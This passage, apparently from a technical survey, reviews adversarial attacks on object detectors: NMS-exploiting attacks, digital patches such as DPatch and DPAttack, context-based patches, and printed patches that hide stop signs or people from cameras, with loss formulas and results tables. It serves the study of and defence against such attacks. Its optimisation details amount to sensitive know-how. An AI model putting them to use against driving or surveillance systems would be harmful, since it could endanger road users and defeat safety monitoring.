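Zhou and colleagues argue that only NumbOD fools both classification and localization, because in their example pictures LGP changes the labels but leaves the boxes on the objects. The mAP figures can't confirm this because they don't separate the two kinds of error.

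### Gradients, fixed rules and detectors without NMS

TOG, Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and NumbOD need a differentiable loss because each follows a gradient back through the network to the pixels. NMS provides no useful gradient. It either keeps or deletes each box, so a small change in a score usually has no effect and occasionally swaps one box for another. Daedalus and Phantom Sponges instead optimise box scores and areas, which are differentiable and largely determine which boxes NMS keeps. An attacker without gradients can still search by trial and error, as *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022) does by sending altered images to the detector and using only the boxes and top scores that remain after NMS.

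Removing NMS would not stop TOG or NumbOD, because they corrupt the network's own outputs. Phantom Sponges and ShiftAttack depend on NMS's fixed rule, since Phantom Sponges exploits the time it takes to run and ShiftAttack exploits the way it deletes boxes. Daedalus would still partly work without NMS. Its tiny, high-scoring boxes would still be false detections, but it could produce thousands of them only if the detector outputs thousands of candidates.

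DETR uses a fixed number of queries and no NMS, which limits both the number of false boxes and the time spent processing them. *TrackFlood* (2026) confirms that attacks relying on NMS to cause delay do not carry over directly to detectors without it, including YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR. It instead attacks the tracker, which links detections across video frames, so a system can still slow down after its detector has finished.

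ShiftAttack should also lose its main effect on DETR. If a badly placed query gets a higher score, no later rule deletes the well-placed one, so DETR is more likely to detect the same object twice. But the network has learned to suppress duplicates, and an attacker might be able to exploit this to suppress the well-placed box.

Removing NMS does not protect a detector against attacks on its outputs. NumbOD reduced Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, from 60.79 to 1.69 mAP on COCO and from 78.51 to 3.22 on VOC. Yahn (2025, *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*) reports that existing attacks work poorly against transformer detectors, but with full access to the model, NumbOD did more damage to Deformable DETR on COCO than to the convolutional VFNet.

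## Patches added to digital images, and whether a second stage resists them

The attacks described so far can change any pixel in the image, mostly by small amounts. A patch attack changes only a small region, usually with no limit on how far the pixel values there can move. If the mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker finds $\delta$ with the same gradient methods as before, often over many images so that one patch works on all of them. Pasting the patch into an image file spares the attacker the losses that come with printing it and filming it with a camera.

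### How a small region affects distant predictions

Each number in a feature map depends on a limited area of the image, called its receptive field. A patch can alter every feature whose receptive field overlaps it. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which presents a provable defence against patches, gives a bound on how many features that is. Along each side of the grid, it is

$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

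for a patch $p$ pixels wide, a receptive field $r$ pixels wide and features $s$ pixels apart.

Suppose the receptive field is 200 pixels wide and the features are 16 pixels apart. A 40 × 40 patch in the middle of a 1,000 × 600 photograph can alter 15 × 15 = 225 of the feature grid's roughly 2,400 positions. The patch covers less than 0.3% of the pixels but can alter about 9% of the positions. With a receptive field of 33 pixels, it could alter only 25 positions.

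Wide receptive fields let detectors learn to use an object's surroundings to help identify it. A blurred shape on a road, for example, is more likely to be a car than a boat. An attacker can exploit this use of context by placing a misleading patch beside an object instead of on it.

The RPN passes on only about 300 proposals and SSD keeps only 200 boxes, so a patch that produces hundreds of high-scoring boxes can crowd out real objects. Boxes on a distant patch can't delete a real object's box through NMS, because they don't overlap it.

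### DPatch: the patch as the only object

Google researchers had already made a patch that caused image classifiers to label images "toaster". In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) showed an example in which this patch had no effect on Faster R-CNN, which still found every object. They attributed this to the number of regions that a detector examines, and argued that a patch has to attack the class labels and the boxes together.

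DPatch does this by relabelling the training images. The attacker deletes the true objects from each image's list and enters the patch as the only object, with its own position, size and a chosen class. The attack then minimises the detector's ordinary training loss on this false list:

$$\hat P = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,P);\, y_t, B_t)\big]$$

Here $A$ pastes patch $P$ into image $x$ at position $s$, $B_t$ is the patch's box, and $y_t$ is the chosen class. In Faster R-CNN, this loss pushes the RPN to assign high objectness to the patch and low objectness everywhere else. In YOLO, it does the same to the grid cells' confidence. The published formula for the untargeted version instead raises the loss on the true objects, but the training procedure Liu and colleagues describe still uses the patch's box, with the label 0.

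The table gives mAP on VOC 2007. The targeted patches had the labels "tv" for Faster R-CNN and "person" for YOLO.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted | 2.90 | 3.4 |
| Targeted | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Trained on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |

(The paper prints 0 for the untargeted patch on YOLO, but its scores for the 20 classes average 3.4.)

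The choice of class mattered far more than size or position. After 200,000 training steps on Faster R-CNN, patches labelled "cow" and "tv" left the detector below 1 mAP, while "bike" and "boat" left it at about 25 and 34. Enlarging the "cow" patch from 20 × 20 pixels to 80 × 80 lowered mAP only from 0.38 to 0.29. A "bike" patch left 25.51 mAP at random positions and 25.14 in a fixed corner. Liu and colleagues concluded that location does not matter, but they tested this only with "bike", one of the two weak classes. Nguyen and colleagues, who later ran DPatch for a few steps, found it sensitive to location and more likely to succeed where there were objects.

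The box objective often failed. For the "bike" patch, the class loss reached almost zero after 100,000 steps, but the box loss was still high at 200,000, so the detector reported a bike with an inaccurate box. The same happened with the "person" patch on YOLO, but that patch still reduced mAP to 1.85, so a patch can evidently hide other objects without getting an accurate box of its own.

To explain the attack, Liu and colleagues counted candidate boxes by location. The boxes were spread across clean images but clustered around the patch when it was added. This is consistent with competition between boxes, but in YOLO a box on the patch does not displace a box on the dog. For the dog to go undetected, its own score must also fall, so the patch must change features at a distance.

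### When the pixel values have to be valid

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found a serious flaw in these results. DPatch never clips its pixels to the legal range, so a patch can contain values that no image file can store or camera record. They repeated the attack on YOLOv3 with and without clipping, and compared it with a simpler method that raises the training loss on the true objects. The table gives mAP on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

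| Setting | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any values, fixed corner | 55.4 | 9.2 | 0.25 |
| Legal values, varied position, angle, size and brightness | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |

The second row differs in more than the clipping, so clipping may not explain the whole difference between the rows. But both methods were tested under the same conditions, and DPatch did much less damage. The flaw also casts doubt on DPatch's almost perfect transfer between Faster R-CNN and YOLO, since extreme inputs could disrupt any network.

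Lee and Kolter suspect that the false list of objects is the problem. The patch lies in a single grid cell, and once the detector recognises it there, the loss is low. Finding a dog elsewhere then adds only an objectness error. Their attack instead raises the loss on the true objects, so every cell with an object contributes, and the loss rises most when the detector misses them all. The resulting patch contained zebra-like stripes and attracted most of the candidate boxes.

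### Patches that exploit context

False detections on the patch can also lower mAP, so neither of these tests measures how much damage comes from context. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of context in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They put a 100 × 100 patch in the top-left corner of 416 × 416 images, covering under 6% of the area, and kept only images in which no object of the target class touched the patch. They also removed false detections on the patch before computing mAP.

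Their attack raises YOLOv2's classification loss for one chosen class at the cells that contain it, without targeting objectness. With a new patch for each image, the mean over the 20 VOC classes fell from 76.04 to 55.42. White patches and random noise made no difference. One patch per class, trained on half the images and tested on the other half, was about as effective, lowering the mean from 76.85 to 56.24. The effect varied widely by class, with "aeroplane" falling from 79 to 30 and "dining table" hardly changing.

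Saha and colleagues then replaced the later filters in YOLOv2 with 1 × 1 filters, which do not combine information from adjacent positions. The patch stopped working entirely, with 59.55 mAP on clean images and 59.57 on attacked ones. This is strong evidence that the attack works through the receptive field. However, the change lowered clean accuracy by 17 points, so the modified detector scored only about three points more under attack than the ordinary one.

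A milder defence penalised the detector during training whenever features outside an object's box influenced that object's score. It kept clean accuracy at 76.09 and raised accuracy under attack to 64.84, which recovered less than half of the loss caused by the attack.

### Faint patches in the background

Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, also left the objects untouched, but used patches too faint to notice. Their "single shot module" is the whole network in a one-stage detector and the RPN in a two-stage one, so their attack on a two-stage detector does not target the second stage.

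The method minimises the sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{TPC}} + L_{\text{TPS}} + L_{\text{FPC}}, \qquad L_{\text{TPC}} = -\sum_j z_j \log s_j^{\hat c}, \qquad L_{\text{FPC}} = -\sum_j r_j \log s_j^{c'}$$

The true-positive class loss, $L_{\text{TPC}}$, applies to boxes that fit an object well ($z_j = 1$) and raises the score of the strongest wrong class $\hat c$. In an RPN, the only wrong class is background. The true-positive shape loss, $L_{\text{TPS}}$, applies to the same boxes and is the shape loss that *TransRPN* later reused. The false-positive class loss, $L_{\text{FPC}}$, applies to boxes that overlap a patch but no object ($r_j = 1$) and raises the score of the most likely object class $c'$, so that the detector reports objects that are not there.

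The attack groups neighbouring objects and places three small patches near each group, where the gradient is strongest but at least a fifth of the largest object's side length away. At every step, the patches grow slightly in the direction that adds the most gradient. The attack stops after 250 steps, or earlier if no well-fitting boxes remain or the noise becomes too strong.

Li and colleagues tested five versions of Faster R-CNN and eight one-stage detectors on 2,000 COCO images. The published version of the paper (2019) reports that performance fell by about 42% for both groups at an IoU threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, it fell by about 40% for two-stage detectors and 47% for one-stage detectors. These are relative drops. Averaging the published scores gives the following figures:

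| | Two-stage, IoU 0.5 | One-stage, IoU 0.5 | Two-stage, IoU 0.7 | One-stage, IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean mAP, clean | 61.8 | 49.1 | 50.1 | 38.1 |
| Mean mAP, attacked | 36.3 | 27.8 | 29.7 | 20.0 |
| Points lost | 25.6 | 21.3 | 20.4 | 18.0 |
| Relative drop, all three losses | 41% | 43% | 41% | 47% |
| Relative drop, class loss only | 33% | 24% | 35% | 29% |
| Relative drop, shape loss only | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
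| Relative drop, false-positive loss only | 20% | 38% | 18% | 31% |

The two-stage detectors lost more points but started from higher scores, so they lost a similar share of their accuracy. The noise used against them was also weaker, because Li and colleagues required a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 35 decibels for two-stage detectors and 30 for one-stage detectors. These limits correspond to root mean square changes of at most about 4.5 and 8.

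Adding the shape loss to the class loss made little difference, as with TransRPN. For a version of YOLOv2, mAP was 26.9 after an attack using the shape loss alone, 35.7 using the class loss alone, and 35.3 using both. Li and colleagues suggest that the combined attack stops early. The vanishing gradient of $L_{\text{TPS}}$ may also contribute.

In the 2018 preprint's tests, the patches' effect faded with distance from the object, well before the theoretical edge of the receptive field. Widely spaced objects needed three patches each, while closely packed ones needed about 1.2 each, because one patch could affect several objects at once.

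Small objects were the easiest to hide. In the VGG-16 detector, mAP fell from 19.5 to 4.4 for the smallest of four size groups, but only from 64.1 to 60.7 for the largest. A small object fills less of a receptive field, so the background takes up more of it. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with noise added to the whole image. In one of their transfer tests, a ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN lost 27% of its mAP on small objects and 14% on large ones.

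Large objects were more vulnerable in the detector with a ResNet-152 backbone, where the score for the largest group fell from 72.0 to 43.2. The second stage has the same design in both detectors, so the difference probably comes from the backbone, perhaps because a deeper network has a wider receptive field.

### Thin patches across the object

Wu, Dai and Xia (2020), in *DPAttack*, spread a few changed pixels over as much of the object as possible. They entered a competition that allowed at most ten patches per image and changes to at most 2% of the pixels. They drew thin lines rather than a solid square inside each object's box, arranging them as a grid or a star shape they call an "asteroid".

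The formula from *DetectorGuard* shows that a long, thin patch can reach more feature positions than a square patch with the same number of pixels. If features are 16 pixels apart and have a receptive field of 33 pixels, a 40 × 40 square reaches 5 × 5 = 25 positions. A line 400 pixels long and 4 pixels wide also changes 1,600 pixels but reaches 27 × 3 = 81 positions.

The loss counts only scores above the detector's cut-off $t$:

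$$L = \sum_{i}\sum_{c} \max\big(0,\; f_i^c(x') - t\big)$$

Once a box's scores fall below the cut-off for every class, it no longer affects the gradient, so the attack concentrates on the remaining boxes, much as DAG does with its active targets. New false boxes that score above the cut-off add to the loss, so the attack suppresses them too.

The table shows the results on COCO images. "Cleared" means the detector reported nothing in the image, and "boxes left" compares the number of detections before and after the attack.

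| Pattern | YOLOv4, cleared | YOLOv4, boxes left | Faster R-CNN, cleared | Faster R-CNN, boxes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1 × 1 lines | 75% | 18.6% | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| Grid, 2 × 2 lines | 100% | 0% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Grid, 3 × 3 lines | 100% | 0% | 86.5% | 8.6% |
| Asteroid, full size | 100% | 0% | 78.8% | 7.6% |

Faster R-CNN resisted the patches better with every pattern, even though they changed slightly more pixels in its images. The gap was widest for the sparsest pattern, one horizontal and one vertical line. With more lines, Faster R-CNN still lost more than 90% of its boxes.

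The table compares only one detector of each kind, and their backbones differ, so the evidence is narrower than it appears. The competition dataset had 1,000 images, but the success rates for individual patterns are all multiples of 1/52 to within rounding, which suggests a test on about 50 images. Clearing an image is also harder if the detector reports more boxes before the patch is added.

### Why a second stage might help

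Wu and colleagues give two reasons for Faster R-CNN's resistance. One is that its features have smaller receptive fields, because its feature map shrinks the image by a factor of 4, compared with 32 in YOLOv4. They confuse the shrinkage factor, $s$ in the formula above, with the receptive field, $r$. A finely spaced map can still have wide receptive fields if many layers come before it. The shrinkage factor also varies within each type of detector. The original Faster R-CNN has features about 16 pixels apart, and YOLO detectors since YOLOv3 predict on several grids, some with spacing finer than 32 pixels.

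Their other reason is region pooling. The second stage uses features from the whole proposal, so a patch on one part of a dog leaves clean evidence in the rest. This is plausible for small patches and would explain why Faster R-CNN did best against the single cross. But if the receptive fields are wide, the patch has already altered features across the dog before the second stage pools them, and pooling does not undo this. Pooling that keeps the largest value in each cell, as in *Fast R-CNN*, may even give more weight to a patch that produces unusually strong features.

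Li and colleagues propose a third mechanism. They report that their shape loss is less effective against two-stage detectors because the second stage refines the boxes again and can correct the damage. Their scores do not support this. The shape loss lowered mAP by the same proportion in one-stage and two-stage detectors at both IoU thresholds, even though the noise used against the two-stage detectors was weaker. If the second refinement had repaired the boxes, the two groups should have differed most at the 0.7 threshold, where accurate boxes matter more.

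The second stage seems to help against fabricated objects. With the false-positive loss alone, one-stage detectors lost 38% of their mAP at the lower threshold, while two-stage detectors lost 20%. The second stage can still reject a false proposal from the RPN by labeling it as background. The stricter noise limit may explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it, because the class loss degraded two-stage detectors more despite the same limit. The attack did not target the second stage, so an attacker who included that stage's losses, as later attacks on Faster R-CNN do, might remove much of the advantage.

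### Evidence from wider comparisons

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues repeat the claim that two-stage detectors are harder to attack, but cite only *DPAttack* for it. Better evidence comes from their own experiments, in which they ran several attacks on a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN and a Darknet-53 YOLOv3, using the COCO validation set and ten steps per attack.

DPatch lowered mAP by 6% on Faster R-CNN and 4% on YOLOv3, but it ran for only ten steps. The attack normally takes up to 200,000, so this result is weak evidence about either detector. DPAttack lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 58.1 to 46.5, a drop of 20%. For YOLOv3, the survey prints a drop of 22.7%, but the scores beside it, 52.8 and 45.0, give 14.8%. YOLOv3 was slightly weaker than Faster R-CNN if the printed percentage is right, and somewhat stronger if the scores are right. Either way, the two detectors didn't differ by nearly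 as much as Wu and colleagues found.

A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) made patches that hide people from 11 detectors, using full knowledge of each one. The table gives the average precision for "person" without any defence. Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an extra output for object outlines.

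| Detector | Stages | Person AP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | One | 4.6 |
| CenterNet | One | 14.7 |
| SSD | One | 16.6 |
| YOLOv2 | One | 21.7 |
| RetinaNet | One | 25.8 |
| YOLOv3 | One | 28.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | Two | 28.9 |
| YOLOv4 | One | 40.0 |
| YOLOv5 | One | 46.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two | 46.4 |
| YOLOv7 | One | 65.1 |

Both two-stage detectors score in the upper half, but YOLOv7 did much better than either. The two-stage detectors differ from each other by more than 17 points despite their similar design. The scores are not adjusted for differences in clean accuracy, so they do not measure resistance alone. Zheng and colleagues also combined patches from many attack methods, so their result depends less on one loss than the result in *DPAttack* does.

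*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches made for image classifiers on newer detectors. The patches alone lowered Faster R-CNN's score by only three points of mAP. When they were combined with natural image noise, such as a poor camera might produce, Faster R-CNN fell from 36.88 to 20.89 mAP (a 43% loss), YOLOv8 from 36.69 to 15.87 (57%) and YOLOv11 from 45.66 to 25.54 (44%). The two-stage detector therefore lost proportionally less than YOLOv8 and about as much as YOLOv11.

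### Noise over the whole image

The reasons a second stage resists a patch mostly depend on the patch being small. Region pooling can draw on clean parts of an object only if the patch leaves some unchanged, and a narrow receptive field does not help when every pixel in it has changed. Noise over the whole image should therefore remove most of the second stage's advantage.

TOG's untargeted attack left all the VOC detectors, one-stage and two-stage, below 3 mAP. It removed 56% of Faster R-CNN's mAP and about 60% of YOLOv3's in ten-step tests by Nguyen and colleagues. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that its own whole-image attack succeeded 93.25% of the time on one-stage detectors and 92.47% on two-stage detectors. In the same comparison, DAG and UEA exceeded 90% on one-stage detectors but did worse on two-stage ones, so the choice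 of attack can create a gap between the two groups.

Nguyen and colleagues also used EBAD, a whole-image attack, on four detectors with ResNet-50 backbones, with full access to each detector. The two-stage Faster R-CNN lost 17% of its mAP, the one-stage FCOS and RetinaNet lost 18% and 27%, and DETR lost 8%. The loss for FCOS was much closer to that of Faster R-CNN than to that of RetinaNet.

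## Printed patches and patterned objects

The patches described so far exist only as pixel values in an image file. An attacker who cannot edit the file has to put the pattern on a real object and let a camera record it. In the recorded image, the pattern's size depends on its distance from the camera, its shape on the viewing angle, and its colours on the printer, the light and the camera.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) found that YOLO and Faster R-CNN still recognised stop signs altered to fool a classifier. This was an early reason to doubt that physical attacks on detectors would work. The classifier had received a crop of the sign at a fixed size, whereas a detector has to find the sign and cannot place its box very accurately. They argued that a physical pattern would have to work across changes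 in scale, viewing angle, lighting and the position of the box.

### Averaging over camera conditions

Athalye and colleagues had already developed a way to make patterns survive such changes, for image classifiers. Their method, expectation over transformation (EoT), optimises the average loss over many simulated views instead of the loss on one image. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, adapted it to object detection. For a pattern $\delta$, the general form is

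$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\big[L(M_t(x,\delta),\, y')\big] + c\,\lVert \delta - \delta_0 \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is a background image and $t$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size. $M_t$ transforms the pattern and pastes it into the background, and $y'$ is the label the attacker wants. The last term keeps the pattern close to the object's ordinary appearance $\delta_0$, so a smaller $c$ allows a stronger but more conspicuous pattern. At each step, the attacker estimates the expectation by averaging over randomly sampled backgrounds and transformations.

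To see why averaging matters, suppose a nearby camera records two neighbouring values of the pattern separately, while a distant camera records only their average. The table gives invented figures for how much the attack gains when each value rises by 1.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Near camera | 3 | −1 |
| Distant camera | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 |

An attack computed only for the near camera raises value 1 by 1 and lowers value 2 by 1. It gains 4 at close range and nothing at a distance, because the average of the two values is unchanged. EoT follows the last row and raises both values. It gains only 2 at close range but 4 at a distance, so its average gain is 3, compared with 2 for the near-camera attack.

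Many attacks also add a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring values, called total variation, which discourages fine detail that a distant camera would blur. If $h_k$ is the difference between value $k$ of the pattern and the next value to its right, and $v_k$ the difference from the next value below, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{TV}} = \sum_k \sqrt{h_k^2 + v_k^2}$$

A second penalty, the non-printability score, discourages colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Both penalties entered this field through work by Sharif and colleagues on eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, according to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025).

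### Stop signs

Lu and colleagues published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* in 2017, months after their negative result. The paper describes its patterns for stop signs and faces as the first adversarial examples to fool detectors, including some on physical objects. DAG had already fooled detectors digitally that year, so only the physical part was new. Chen and colleagues object that the perturbation on the stop sign was very large, and that the sign stood out so little from its background that even people would struggle to see it.

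ShapeShifter attacks the class labels of Faster R-CNN's proposals:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r_i \in \text{rpn}(M_t(x,\delta))} L_{\text{cls}}^{(i)}\big(M_t(x,\delta),\, y'\big)\Big] + c\,\lVert \delta - \delta_0 \rVert_2^2$$

The sum runs over the $m$ proposals that survive NMS in the first stage, and NMS provides no useful gradient. At each step, Chen and colleagues therefore run the RPN on the current image, hold the surviving proposals fixed, and follow the gradient of the second stage's class losses. This gradient leaves out how the pattern changes the proposals. ShapeShifter accounts for those changes only by updating the list at every step, whereas DAG attacked about 3,000 proposals. ShapeShifter also keeps pixel values within the valid range, which DPatch did not.

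Chen and colleagues made three kinds of altered stop sign to fool a Faster R-CNN with an Inception-v2 backbone. The model was meant to detect one as a person, one as a sports ball, and one as anything but a stop sign. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read it. Indoors, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (0° to 60°), and ignored detections with a confidence below 30%.

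"Stop sign" was not the top label in 93% of the photographs of each sign. The detector gave the "person" sign its intended label in 87% of photographs, but the "sports ball" sign got its intended label in only 40%. The detector usually labelled the "sports ball" sign a cake at 15 feet or less, and always labelled it a sports ball from 20 feet onwards. A sign appears an eighth as wide at 40 feet as at 5 feet, so the detector receives quite a different pattern.

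All three signs failed at 60°. Chen and colleagues had not simulated changes in viewing angle, so EoT did not optimize the signs to withstand them. Fainter versions of the signs also did much worse, and the fainter "person" sign succeeded in 13% of photographs.

In the outdoor test, a car drove slowly towards each adversarial stop sign in a car park from about 200 feet away, with a real stop sign beside it. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It reported the "person" sign as a person in 190 of 405 frames (47%), as a stop sign in one, and as nothing in the other 214. It never reported the "sports ball" sign as a stop sign, but gave it the intended label in only about 36% of 445 frames. It missed the sign with no intended label in 361 of 367 frames and reported it as a bird in the other six. The attack therefore prevented the detector from recognising a stop sign more reliably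 than it produced the intended label, although the loss function targeted labels. Each result comes from one drive, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the number of frames overstates the amount of evidence.

The signs transferred better to some detectors than to others. The table shows in how many of 15 indoor photographs each model still detected a stop sign, even if another label scored higher.

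| Detector | "Person" sign | "Sports ball" sign | Untargeted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-v2 (attacked) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| SSD, MobileNet-v2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| SSD, Inception-v2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

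The "person" sign worked slightly better on one SSD than on the detector it was made for, but failed on most of the other Faster R-CNNs. Distance cannot explain the SSD's misses, because that SSD found the untargeted sign in all 15 photographs. A shared backbone did not guarantee transfer either, since the SSD with the Inception-v2 backbone still found the "person" sign in 11 photographs.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues tested attacks on YOLOv2, a one-stage detector, and found that they succeeded less often outdoors than indoors. A poster covering the whole stop sign hid it from the detector in 202 of 236 frames indoors (85.6%) and in 156 of 215 outdoors (72.5%). Two rectangular stickers did about as well indoors, at 85.0%, but dropped to 63.5% outdoors. They also designed a sticker for a fabrication attack, meant to make YOLOv2 report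 a stop sign where there was none.

### Hiding people by lowering objectness

A stop sign is flat and looks much the same everywhere, and the pattern can cover most of it. People vary in pose and clothing, and a patch leaves the face, hands and legs visible. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé attacked YOLOv2's objectness instead of its class labels. As Bagley and colleagues restate it, their loss is the highest objectness score in the image,

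$$L_{\text{obj}} = \max(\hat o_1, \hat o_2, \dots, \hat o_n)$$

combined with the penalties for abrupt changes and unprintable colours. Wu and colleagues, in their invisibility-cloak study, instead lowered the scores of all the candidate boxes at once:

$$L_{\text{obj}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_i \max\big(S_i + 1,\, 0\big)^2$$

The expectation is over random images $I$ and transformations $\theta$, as in EoT. $S_i$ is a raw score, positive when the detector finds an object. In a one-stage detector it is the score for "person", and in Faster R-CNN the RPN's objectness score, so the attack does not directly target the second stage.

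Suppose four boxes on a person have raw scores of 2, 1, −0.5 and −3. The gradient of the sum gives them weights of 6, 4, 1 and 0, so minimizing the sum lowers the first three scores together and has no effect on the last, which is already far below the detection threshold. Minimizing the maximum lowers only the first score until it drops below the second. Since NMS replaces a suppressed box with the next-best one, lowering the scores together seems more direct, but Wu and colleagues did not compare the two losses in isolation.

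They trained each patch on 10,000 COCO images and first tested it digitally. The table gives average precision for the "person" class. Both Faster R-CNN detectors have ResNet-50 backbones, but one uses a single feature map (C4) and the other uses several (FPN).

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, C4 | Faster R-CNN, FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
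| From Faster R-CNN, C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| From Faster R-CNN, FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| From YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| From YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| From YOLOv2 and FPN together | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |

The grey patch serves as a control because it only covers part of the person. On the FPN detector, it did about half as much damage as the YOLOv2 patch. The YOLOv2 patch worked better on the two Faster R-CNN detectors than the patches made for them, perhaps because the loss used to train those patches stops at the RPN. Training a patch on two detectors together did not clearly improve it. YOLOv3, which was not used to train either patch, scored 39.0 with the combined patch and 18.1 with the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone.

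A patch trained on one class often hid objects of other classes too. On VOC, the "person" patch lowered average precision for buses from 82.9 to 13.5, while a patch trained on buses lowered it only to 18.4. For horses, average precision was lower with a plain grey patch (22.7) than with the patch trained on horses (27.9).

### From the screen to posters and shirts

Wu and colleagues then printed ten patches, including plain and upside-down controls, and photographed people holding them at 15 locations. They took 630 images, including some without a patch. The YOLOv2 patch again lowered average precision most, but it only slightly affected the FPN detector, which had lost about 60 points to it in the digital tests. FCOS was the most vulnerable detector, although no patch had been trained on it. The upside-down patch was not very effective, so the effect depends on the particular pattern, not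 just its colours and shapes.

Wu and colleagues found that simulated transformations helped less than the theory suggests. A patch trained with only resizing did worse by average precision, but the gap shrank when they counted how often the detector missed a person. Adding a simulation of crumpled fabric made the patch worse, which they attribute to the harder optimisation.

They also tested printed sweatshirts in 360 photographs taken at ten locations. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but worked poorly against other detectors. The effect was clearest in average precision, because detectors often split a detected wearer into several partial boxes. FCOS resisted the sweatshirts well, although it was weak against posters.

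To find out why patches lose strength when printed, Wu and colleagues put them on small printed pictures of people and photographed the results. These "paper dolls" avoided most of the problems of real cloth and large prints, yet the patches worked only slightly better on them than on the posters. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the loss mainly to the camera's pixelation, compression and image processing.

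### A comparison in a simulator

In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2020) presented UPC, a single attack that disrupts the RPN and misleads the second stage's classifier and box regression. Comparing UPC with the single-target attacks is hard outdoors because nobody can photograph two patterns under exactly the same conditions.

*PADetBench* (2024) avoids this problem by running entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator. It puts the patterns from 20 published attacks on simulated cars and pedestrians and tests 48 detectors under identical weather, distances and angles. The table gives recall for people, in per cent, on one of the benchmark's measures.

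| Detector | No pattern | Random noise | Thys and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | UPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 54.1 | 54.7 | 43.2 | 46.8 | 41.6 |
| RetinaNet | 52.2 | 54.3 | 47.5 | 48.3 | 43.8 |
| FCOS | 45.0 | 43.8 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 36.4 |
| YOLOv5 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 45.4 | 44.8 |
| YOLOv8 | 43.4 | 42.1 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 43.2 |
| DETR | 55.3 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| DINO | 41.9 | 42.1 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 33.7 |

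UPC had the largest effect on Faster R-CNN and on the two transformer detectors, but almost none on YOLOv8. The attacks by Thys et al. and Wu et al. lowered every detector's recall, but never by as much as in the digital tests. *PADetBench* suggests that such gaps may arise because the detectors are newer than those the attacks were designed for and because the simulated views are more varied. Most attacks lowered recall for people by less than 20%, and a few patterns made people easier to detect.

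Cars seemed far more vulnerable, partly because random noise alone made them harder to detect. Covering a car in noise as a control lowered Faster R-CNN's recall from 77.2% to 37.5%. ACTIVE, the strongest camouflage, lowered it to 14.1%, but another attack, FCA, lowered it only to 50.9%, less than random noise did. DETR's recall fell from 63.6% to 11.4% with random noise alone. The benchmark's success rate compares each attack with an unpainted car, so it counts the effect of any unusual paint as a success. The averages over attacks also need careful interpretation because several of the 20 methods were designed for other tasks, such as depth estimation and tracking.

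### Newer YOLO detectors and transformers

Bagley and colleagues tried to make patches less sensitive to distance by grouping neighbouring pixels into "superpixels", small regions of uniform colour. They trained their patches on YOLOv2 and compared them with the patch from Thys and colleagues on newer detectors. The table gives average precision in digital tests. Each detector's own detections on clean images serve as the correct answers, so it scores 100 on those images.

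| Detector | Random patch | Thys and colleagues | Superpixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (attacked) | 92.2 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
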